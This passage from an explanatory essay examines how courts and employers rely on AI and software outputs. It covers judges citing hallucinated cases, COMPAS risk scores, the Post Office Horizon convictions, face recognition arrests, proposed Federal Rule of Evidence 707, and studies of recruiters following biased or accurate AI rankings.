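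Wingate blamed a clerk's draft, but an Oklahoma state judge who drafted an order citing two nonexistent cases told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research himself. Dechert describes the Oklahoma matter as a judicial misconduct investigation.

A judge can also adopt AI errors without anyone in chambers using AI. In many courts, the winning side drafts an order for the judge to sign. A Georgia judge signed an order that closely followed the prosecutor's draft and denied a new trial to a person convicted of murder. When the case reached the state's Supreme Court, its chief justice found that the order had at least five citations to nonexistent cases and at least five more to cases that didn't support the point. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) quotes him telling the prosecutor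 that the nonexistent cases had already been in her first brief.

When a lawyer files a brief, the other side can read it before the judge rules and has a strong incentive to expose fake cases. Parties can also challenge a risk score or other machine evidence before a judge relies on it. But no opponent checks a judge's order before it takes effect. The parties have to obey the order while they seek a correction or appeal, and a person without a lawyer may never discover that it cites fake cases.

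Later readers also have good reason to trust a court, so they can repeat its mistakes. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit published a notice telling lawyers to check their filings, but it cited Rule 6, on bankruptcy appeals, instead of Rule 46, on disciplining lawyers. A large law firm and another judge repeated the error, which was still on the court's website more than two years later. National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026) found no evidence that AI caused the error.

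A fake case could spread in the same way. A trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, but a lawyer who searches for *Cousins* may find a federal order that cites it and conclude that the case is real. A research tool that searches genuine court documents could also present the case as real, because the order that cites it is genuine.

Known examples involving judges are still rare. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) found four US entries for judges in Charlotin's database in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. Judges write far fewer documents than lawyers, and few judges in Jaitley's survey used AI to inform or make decisions. But eight is probably an undercount, since lawyers may hesitate to accuse a judge they will have to appear before again.

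### Asking an LLM what words mean

None of these judges has defended letting an AI system invent legal authorities, but Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court in Atlanta, has defended openly asking LLMs about the ordinary meaning of words. US courts often give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, which judges usually look up in dictionaries.

*Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) was an insurance dispute that depended partly on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Judge Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both answered that it could. The court decided the case on another ground, but he described the experiment in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. He argued that LLMs learn from huge amounts of everyday writing and so may reflect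 how ordinary people use words. He also discussed risks, including hallucination, training data that omits people whose speech rarely reaches the internet, and the possibility that lawyers or judges would shop around for the answer they wanted.

Newsom tried again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. The question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him had "physically restrained" him. Dictionaries define the two words separately but not the phrase. Newsom put the same question to three LLMs ten times each. The 30 answers varied a little in wording but described much the same idea. He found the slight variation reassuring, because people's definitions of a phrase would also vary somewhat.

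However, repeating an identical question shows only how much the answers vary by chance. An LLM might answer yes 95 times out of 100 to "Is this landscaping?" but only 40 times out of 100 to "Would an ordinary person call this landscaping?" A judge who only repeated the first question would not learn that the answer depends on the wording.

Jonathan Choi, in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), found that LLMs' answers to questions of legal interpretation depended heavily on how he phrased the prompt and which model he used. Purushothama and colleagues found in *Not Ready for the Bench* (2025) that changing a question's format could reverse a model's conclusion, and that the models' answers agreed only weakly to moderately with people's. A judge who wanted a particular result could therefore reword the question until the model gave it.

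Newer models may be more stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. Researchers can partly check answers about ordinary meaning by asking a sample of ordinary speakers what a phrase covers. An LLM that reliably predicted the results of such surveys would be useful to courts that can't run one for every case. Dictionaries deserve the same scrutiny, since judges can also pick whichever dictionary or definition suits them.

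Newsom published his questions and the LLMs' answers, so the parties or another court can reword the questions, try other models and point out if the answers change. Nobody could check Wingate's first order this way until outsiders worked out that AI was involved.

But judges who speak openly about AI can be criticised for it. In a February 2026 opinion in an election case, the Fifth Circuit noted that the trial judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI as an aid in a case on Texas election law. The court acknowledged that it was not certain this was the same case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*, 2026). Zeller, in *5th Circuit Footnote Insinuates Dist. Court Judge Rodriguez Improperly Used AI*, objects that the newspaper article did not support the suggestion of misconduct. Zeller is a lawyer for a technology company,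 but his objection is reasonable. If appeals courts identify no error but still criticise judges for disclosing that they use AI, other judges will have a reason to keep quiet about it.

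## When does a machine's output count as proof?

A court order that cites a case invented by an AI misstates the law. Machine output can also be used to establish a fact about a person, such as whether they are dangerous, stole money or appear in a video. Courts and police sometimes have no rule for accepting these outputs, and the rules they do have differ widely.

### Risk scores and State v. Loomis

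Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report containing scores from COMPAS, a program that compares an offender with data on similar people and rates his risk of reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

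Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process, because the company behind COMPAS keeps its formula secret and because the scores describe groups rather than individuals. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), reasoning that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the report, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could argue that the scores were wrong. But he also needed to know how the formula weighted those answers. Even if every answer was correct, he couldn't find out whether 12 arrests had raised his score by one point or by five.

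The court did limit how judges can use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report with COMPAS scores has to warn the judge that:

- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors;
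- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk;
- the program uses a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

A judge who reads these warnings knows to be careful, but not how careful. It would help her more to know how many of every 100 Wisconsin offenders with a score of eight reoffended, but the state hadn't done that study. The court cited a California study in which the general score reached 0.70 on a standard measure of accuracy. This means that if you picked one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the first would have the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were random.

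The requirement for independent reasons also leaves the scores little role in sentencing. A judge can't rely on a score unless her other reasons are enough to justify the sentence, and in that case she doesn't need it. The scores may still be useful for lesser decisions, such as how often someone on probation should report to an officer.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight", although he had named them among his reasons. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them. He may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced them. Mosier's pilots, for example, "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared.

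### What judges do with scores

Comparing judges' decisions with and without risk scores gives better evidence of the scores' influence than asking judges what influenced them. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made this comparison in Virginia, which introduced a risk assessment for nonviolent offenders in 2002 to help judges send low-risk people to alternatives to prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, they found that the scores led to longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores. Judges gave an alternative sentence to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

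This was partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants, who are the most likely to reoffend. Their leniency need not be a mistake, because a sentence has to reflect blame as well as the risk that the score predicts. A judge may think that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, even if the 19-year-old is more dangerous.

Kentucky's bail judges departed from recommendations even more often. A 2011 law required them to consider a risk assessment and made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk. Stevenson found in separate research that following the recommendations would have given about 90% of defendants immediate release without money bail, but judges granted it to fewer than a third. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that judges overrode the default more often for Black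 defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

A judge who often departs from recommendations can still be strongly influenced by them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares Kentucky cases in which judges received recommendations with cases of similar risk in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 40%. If judges would otherwise have released 40 of 100 such defendants without money bail, a 40% increase would raise that to 56. The judges would still reject the recommendation in 44 cases, but it would have changed the result in 16.

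Albright argues that a lenient recommendation protects judges from blame if someone they release commits a violent crime. This protection may have helped defendants by making judges less afraid to release them.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, has the strongest design. It reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail in 1,891 first-arrest cases. Seeing it made little difference to decisions overall. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found that judges went against the recommendation in about 30% of cases, and that providing it did not make their decisions measurably more accurate.

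Judges agreed with the recommendation in roughly 70% of cases, but most of that agreement can't have been deference, because their decisions were much the same when they hadn't seen it. The recommendation was based on many of the same facts the judges considered. One county can't represent every court, but together these studies make it hard to argue that judges simply follow a score.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

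English criminal courts start from a presumption that a computer was working correctly, whereas no rule obliges a judge to believe a risk score. The Post Office cases show how this presumption can harm defendants. In the late 1990s, the Post Office began installing Horizon, which was accounting software and not AI, in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches, were responsible for any gap between the money they held and the amount Horizon showed they should hold. Faults in the software made it show shortfalls when no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

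Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred a computer record from evidence unless the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the record. The Post Office wanted the rule repealed, according to the Law Gazette, and in 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended this. Since 2000, courts have presumed that the computer was working. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

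A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty. The prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But in the Horizon cases, the evidence of a fault was inside a system that the Post Office controlled. As Computer Weekly describes it, a subpostmaster had to explain Horizon's problems to a jury when she could only point to the shortfall. The prosecution was using that same shortfall as proof of theft.

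Suppose 90 branches report a shortfall, 60 because someone stole money and 30 because of a software fault, and the accounts look the same in every case. One in three of the accused subpostmasters is then innocent. A court that presumes the software worked rules out the only explanation that would clear them. Even careful jurors who aren't impressed by technology could convict an innocent person, because the court has already told them to believe the software over the subpostmaster.

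The presumption wasn't the only cause of the wrongful convictions. Some prosecutions began before it took effect, and many subpostmasters pleaded guilty. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. A rule that required proof of reliability would have helped only if the trial courts had insisted on honest answers. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by an Act of 24 May 2024.

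Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government asked for evidence between January and April 2025. In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69, and in March she proposed a more flexible amendment. It would have removed the presumption and admitted computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it on 10 March. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister wanted to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026) shows that the bill became law on 8 May without Chakrabarti's amendment, which left the presumption in place.

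The government is reasonably worried about restoring the old rule. Section 69 could now cover text messages, emails and social media posts, so prosecutors might have to prove that a phone worked before showing the jury a threat sent from it. In a 2025 paper, the UK government therefore suggested a reform that would cover conclusions generated by software, including AI, but not messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Arbuthnot told the Lords that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of reliability or authenticity than England does, and that their criminal courts still function.

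New procedural rules would also have to ensure that accused people can get access to the system behind the evidence. In the same debate, as recorded by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone accused because of a glitch could make her case without proper access to the system. The question still matters because subpostmasters who used Capture, the program before Horizon, are also trying to clear their names. The Post Office was opposing the first of those appeals in March 2026.

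### How a look-alike becomes a suspect

A face recognition search usually starts with a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a set of numbers, compares it with the numbers for every photograph in a database, and lists the most similar faces in order. The person in the still may not be on the list, because he may not be in the database.

An examiner then picks a candidate from the list, and a detective may show his photograph to a witness alongside several others. If she chooses him, the police have an eyewitness identification. A jury might hear only about the witness and never learn that the police found him through software.

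The New York Times reported on the case of Trevis Williams in August 2025. In February of that year, a woman in Manhattan told police that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. She described a man about 5 feet 6 inches tall who weighed about 160 pounds. The police ran a grainy security camera image through face recognition software, which returned several possible matches, including Williams. He is 6 feet 2 inches tall and weighed about 230 pounds.

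The police put his photograph in a line-up, and the woman picked him out. They arrested him in April and he spent more than two days in jail, though he insisted that he wasn't the man in the image. Data from his phone later placed him about 12 miles away at the time of the crime. Prosecutors dropped the case in July.

The New York police treat a face recognition match as a lead, which doesn't by itself justify an arrest. In this case, the line-up seemed to supply the missing evidence. But the man the search returned was eight inches taller than the man the woman described, which police would have found if they had compared the heights. Before arresting him, they could also have checked where his phone had been, or asked which delivery workers had been at the building.

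The line-up was a poor check because the witness and the software could make the same mistake. Suppose police hold 100 line-ups, 50 with the culprit and 50 with an innocent suspect, and witnesses pick 30 of the 50 culprits. If the innocent suspects look no more like the culprit than anyone else does, witnesses might pick 5 of them, and 86% of the suspects they pick will be guilty. But if software selected the innocent suspects for their resemblance to the culprit, witnesses might pick 20 of them, and only 60% will be guilty. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the effect isn't in doubt, so a detective who treats the witness as independent confirmation will be too confident.

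Police have skipped these checks in other cases too. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 police departments whose detailed records it examined had arrested people identified by software, without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. We can't tell from this how often matches are wrong, since nobody publishes a count of all searches and their results. A correct match can also lead police to a culprit they would never have found otherwise. The evidence supports using a match to decide whom to investigate, provided that police then carry out the investigation.

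### The puzzle of statistical proof

Suppose the police had better statistics on their match and could say that the suspect was 90% likely to be guilty. Philosophers have long asked whether such a probability could ever be enough to convict.

In one version of the puzzle, 100 prisoners are in a yard when a riot breaks out. A camera shows that 90 rioted and 10 did not, but nobody can make out any faces. A prosecutor charges one prisoner, chosen at random. The chance that he rioted is 90%, yet convicting him seems wrong. Requiring more than 90% for proof beyond reasonable doubt doesn't seem to resolve the puzzle, because the case against him seems hardly better if 99 of the 100 rioted, and courts do convict people on the word of witnesses who are less than 99% reliable.

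Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that proof needs an appropriate causal connection with the fact it is supposed to prove. If a guard saw this prisoner throw a chair, the throwing caused the guard's testimony. The camera's count has no such connection to what this particular prisoner did.

In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed sensitivity as a different test. Evidence is sensitive if we probably wouldn't have believed the accused guilty had he been innocent. A guard probably wouldn't have testified against an innocent prisoner, but the count would have been equally damning. They think sensitivity matters mainly because of incentives. If the state convicts everyone who was in the yard, a prisoner gains nothing by standing aside.

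Martin Smith argues in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) that evidence should be judged mainly by whether an error would need explaining. If the guard's testimony is false, there must be some reason, such as bad light or a grudge. But no explanation is needed if the prisoner turns out to be one of the ten who stood aside, because somebody had to be.

All three accounts help explain the unease about COMPAS. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if he has never committed a violent offence. If he then harms nobody, that needs no special explanation, because some people with such scores never harm anyone. Enoch's point about incentives also applies, because COMPAS relies largely on criminal history, which a person can't change by behaving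 well now. But a judge who sets the terms of probation has to make some prediction, and she too bases her hunches on what similar people have done. The puzzle is therefore a stronger objection to using a score to prove guilt or increase punishment than to using it to decide how much supervision someone needs.

A face recognition match can be wrong by chance, even though it seems more specific to one person because it starts with an image of the culprit. If the software wrongly matches one photograph in 100,000 and police search 10 million, they should expect about 100 wrong matches. The suspect could be one of them without anything unusual having happened, just as the accused prisoner could be the one who stood aside. By contrast, if a DNA profile would match one person in a billion, a search of the same size would produce an average of only 0.01 false matches. Both kinds of evidence are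 statistical, so their value as proof seems to depend on whether the statistics leave other plausible suspects.

Horizon creates a problem for Smith's account. If the software showed a shortfall when no money was missing, a fault in the software would have to explain it. On Smith's account, the evidence therefore seems to be the kind that can support a conviction, yet courts convicted innocent people on it. The need for an explanation protects the accused only if somebody looks for one, and the presumption that computers work properly gave the courts a reason not to look.

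The philosophical tests can also lead to more wrongful convictions. If courts reject a statistical method that is right 99% of the time and accept witnesses who are right 90% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 people they convict will be innocent, instead of 10. Enoch's argument about incentives is the best available reason to accept those extra wrongful convictions, but its strength depends on whether people's behaviour would change.

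### Proposed Rule 707

US federal courts already test the reliability of expert evidence. Under Rule 702, an expert's opinion must help the jury, rest on sufficient facts, come from reliable methods and apply those methods reliably to the case. An expert who uses AI must meet the same standard. But a party might be able to avoid it by presenting the output through someone who merely "pressed the button" (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). The committee's example is a witness who presents a face recognition result without knowing how the system works.

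The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). The title of his paper proposes a "hearsay solution", but the committee thinks the hearsay rule, which restricts evidence of what someone said outside court, probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is to cross-examine the speaker and nobody can cross-examine a program.

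The committee proposed Rule 707, which would apply the tests in Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. It voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, and the public could comment until 16 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The Justice Department cast the only vote against. It later predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and argued that existing rules were enough, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Trial lawyers feared that the draft would catch routine evidence such as location data and security footage. Others worried about the price of experts, which is harder for poor defendants to pay than for companies. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that unexamined AI evidence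 was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases.

On 7 May 2026, the committee put the rule on hold but revised its text. The new draft covers only "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The accompanying note says that if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, a court should usually exclude that result, unless an expert shows how developers trained the system and proves that its error rate is low. This is close to computational reliabilism, because good testing can make up for opacity. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it, the reverse of the English presumption.

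Even if Rule 707 passed, it would leave large gaps. Federal evidence rules generally don't apply at sentencing or when police seek an arrest warrant, so the rule wouldn't cover scores like Loomis's in a federal sentencing, or a match like Williams's in a federal warrant application. The narrower wording might also exclude ordinary accounting software like Horizon, which records transactions and doesn't make predictions or recommendations.

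The committee planned to question technology experts at its autumn 2026 meeting before deciding whether a rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version of the rule is more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

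## Do recruiters check an AI system's ranking?

At most companies, a person is supposed to review an application before the company rejects it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure that only 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. Whether this review protects applicants depends on what the reviewer does when the software is wrong or biased.

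### Following biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Many had a little experience of hiring or managing people, but they were not professional recruiters. Each participant read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. The researchers generated the work histories with an LLM and kept those that other people had rated about equally good. The fifth résumé was a filler from an unqualified candidate, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose it.

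Picking three of the four qualified candidates means choosing two from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could measure how often advice changed which group participants favoured. Participants first chose without advice, then saw three kinds of AI recommendation in random order. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real LLMs had in a simulation, or reversed that preference. Completely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

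The results cover 1,526 choices. The table shows those for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| Advice | How often the advice favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Complete bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
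| Complete bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, participants followed completely biased advice about 85% of the time.

The four candidates were equally qualified, so following the advice did the imaginary employer no harm, and these figures don't measure over-reliance in the usual sense. A participant who couldn't tell the candidates apart was behaving sensibly, as far as she knew, when she let the software choose. Skitka's students, by contrast, had instruments that showed the automated aid was wrong.

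The experiment still shows that a human reviewer can leave an AI system's racial preference almost unchanged. An applicant misses out on an interview because of his race, while the employer is no worse off. Real applicants near a cut-off are often hard to separate too, so a biased ranking could do a lot of damage there without anyone making an obvious mistake.

The bias was also hard to see from a single case. Each participant saw completely biased advice only once, and software that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time. A recruiter who sees hundreds of lists is more likely to notice bias, and an employer that counts the recommendations is even more likely to.

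People with a low opinion of the AI's advice could still be swayed by it. Among participants who rated the recommendations as poor, choices still shifted by about 45 percentage points when completely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs. Among those who called the recommendations unimportant, the shift was about 49 points in that situation, but only about 4 when the completely biased advice matched common stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues think people may resist familiar biases more easily. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so the idea needs a separate test.

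Participants took an implicit association test either before or after choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures when, for example, White identities and high status are assigned to the same key. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs.

This evidence is promising but weak. The order of the tasks had a significant effect overall, but no comparison between particular groups was significant. The 13% is also an average across every kind of advice, including no advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices. An employer could reasonably try the test, but shouldn't count on it to offset the effect of biased software.

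### Better software and less effort

The Washington experiment can't show whether people notice when software recommends the wrong person, because its candidates were equally good. For an earlier study, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software engineering job and told them to judge only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included each person's maths score, so he could mark every decision right or wrong. More accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

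He randomly gave recruiters one of three AI systems or none, and told them roughly how accurate their system was. They practised with feedback on the first 12 applications, and the last 32 counted. The table gives approximate results, calculated from his statistical estimates.

| AI system | Its accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
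| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Recruiters with the better system spent much less time on each application than those with the weaker one, which Dell'Acqua describes as "falling asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the better system spent about as long as those with no AI, so it would be just as accurate to say that the weaker system made recruiters more attentive. The groups barely differed in how often they clicked to reveal more of an application.

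His explanation is that a better system makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose a recruiter values a correct decision at $10, and a thorough check costs her $2 of effort and always finds the right answer. Checking is then worth $8. If the AI is 75% likely to be right, following it is worth $7.50, so she checks and is always right. If it is 85% likely to be right, following it is worth $8.50, so she doesn't check, and she makes more mistakes than she did with the weaker system because she is now right only 85% of the time.

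This depends on checking being very effective, which it wasn't in the experiment, where recruiters without AI were right only 72% of the time. The weaker system's one-point advantage over the better one could easily be due to chance. On another scale, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, the advantage was borderline statistically significant.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) points out that the better system would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time. He concludes that employers should remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one, instead of looking for ways to keep them alert. Collins also quotes a popular book's claim that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none. Dell'Acqua's figures show that they did slightly, but not significantly, better.

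Recruiters rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations from the better system. Their final accuracy was 74%, so they must have corrected about 8 errors and replaced about 18 right answers with wrong ones. Overriding 26 recommendations at random would have corrected about 4 errors and made about 22 right answers wrong. The recruiters therefore had some ability to spot mistakes, but not nearly enough to justify overriding so often. With the weaker system, they rejected about 47 of every 100 recommendations and introduced about as many errors as they corrected.

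Even recruiters who knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time overrode it in about 15% of cases. More experienced recruiters benefited less from this system. A recruiter who has spent years judging applicants may find it hard to accept that her judgement adds nothing to a particular task.

This does not mean employers should always follow the software. Dell'Acqua could tell recruiters how accurate each system was because he knew every applicant's score. An employer rarely knows how accurate its own software is, partly because of the selective labels problem. A job also usually requires more than one measurable skill.

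### Managers who overrule a test

Employers can at least see how long the people they hire stay. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) used length of stay to study a job test at 15 companies. The jobs were simple service work, similar to data entry or call-centre work, and the median worker stayed 99 days. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated each of them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colour but could hire whomever they liked.

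The test became available at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. This suggests that the colours were informative and that managers made some use of them.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired one applicant over another with a better colour. Suppose ten people apply for two jobs, five of them green, three yellow and two red. A manager who hires one green and one yellow applicant makes four exceptions, because she chose the yellow over the four remaining greens. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds over the other eight applicants, so her exception rate is 25%. In the study, the rate averaged 22% across groups of applicants.

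Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who left sooner, even when they had similar applicants to choose from. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those decisions should have led to better hires. There was also no evidence that managers were giving up length of service to get faster workers. Where data on output per hour were available, overruling the test more often was not associated with higher output.

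This is good evidence that many managers overrule a useful test too often, but it doesn't show that they should never overrule it. The study compares managers who made many exceptions with those who made few, and some exceptions may have been excellent. Hoffman and colleagues also had no data on job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the study would wrongly count that hire as an exception. A manager at an unattractive workplace might therefore seem to overrule the test often and lose workers quickly. The researchers tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location.

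The managers and Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem much more independent than the Washington participants, possibly because the Washington candidates were so similar that participants had no strong opinion that conflicted with the advice. If so, recruiters may follow software when they see little difference between candidates and overrule it when they have a favourite, but neither is a way of checking whether the software is right.

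A newer field experiment used AI to collect information but not to judge applicants. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview, along with a standardised test, and decided whom to hire. AI-led interviews increased job offers by 12%, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. More offers don't necessarily mean better hires, but the result suggests that AI can help recruiters find suitable people without ranking them.

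### Why bias disappears in the average

An employer can check a ranking for bias by counting how many people the system recommends from each group. Under the US four-fifths rule, a job shows adverse impact if any group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's.

For example, if software recommends 120 of 200 White applicants (60%) and 42 of 100 Black applicants (42%) for a job, the ratio of the two rates is 0.70. That is below 0.80, and a gap this large would rarely arise by chance with 300 applicants. If the software had recommended 12 of 20 White applicants and 4 of 10 Black applicants, the ratio would be lower, at 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap.

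The pymetrics hiring models passed this test when Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions. But when they examined positions separately, 136 of the 772 with enough applicants of known race failed the test for adverse impact on Black applicants. Some positions will fail by chance when hundreds are tested, so the researchers applied a stricter statistical standard, and about 82 of the 772 (10.6%) still failed.

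Those positions attracted 26% of applications from Black applicants. In computing and mathematical jobs, 17% of positions failed, compared with 3% in sales. For Asian applicants, 5% of positions failed, and these received 15% of their applications. If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the failing positions as often as the most-selected group, it would have recommended about 40,000 more of their applications. These failures occurred even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model.

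In Stanford HAI's example of how pooling hides such problems, software often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 350 of 500 (70%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Finance | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Both | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |

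The pooled rates are identical, yet the finance job has a ratio of 0.67. A Black applicant who wants to work in finance doesn't benefit if the software selects Black applicants at a higher rate for warehouse jobs. In the pymetrics data, the many positions that passed diluted the ones that failed. Very few positions had an adverse impact on White applicants, so there were few opposite results to cancel out the failures.

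New York City requires bias audits of hiring software, but Bommasani and colleagues report that the city's worked example appears to pool data from different positions and even different employers. A vendor could pass such an audit even if some of its models failed badly.

A low ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The researchers don't know whether the employers could have used a fairer method that worked as well. The researchers probably also missed some adverse impact, because about 60% of applicants didn't report their race.

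The study also has no data on how human screeners would have treated the same applicants, although the researchers write in their summary for Stanford HAI that AI hiring tools "increase racial bias". The closest comparison they offer is an experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies and found discrimination against distinctively Black names in about 7% of positions. That is lower than 10.6%, but the two studies cover different jobs and measure discrimination differently, so the gap is weak evidence that software is worse than people.

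### Rejected by every employer

If one recruiter misjudges an applicant, the next may see her strengths, but this is less likely if both employers use the same software. Suppose 1,600 people each apply to the same four employers, and every employer rejects half of them. All four would reject about 100 people if their decisions were independent, but 800 if they all followed the same ranking.

| Employers that recommend the applicant | If employers decide independently | If they share one ranking and cut-off |
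|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 800 |
| One | 400 | 0 |
| Two | 600 | 0 |
| Three | 400 | 0 |
| Four | 100 | 800 |

If the four employers decide independently, the chance that all of them reject an applicant is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If they share one ranking and cut-off, they all reject the same people, so the chance is 50%. Employers are no stricter when they share a ranking, since both columns total 3,200 recommendations, but all the recommendations go to the same half of the applicants.

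Real employers fall between independent decisions and a single shared ranking. Among people who applied to four pymetrics positions, 10% received "do not recommend" from all four. If the models had each rejected 42% to 50% of applicants independently, roughly 3% to 6% would have. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten, compared with about 0.1% if the decisions were independent and the rejection rate were 50%. Results from different models were clearly linked, but the figure for four applications is still much closer to independence than to a single ranking.

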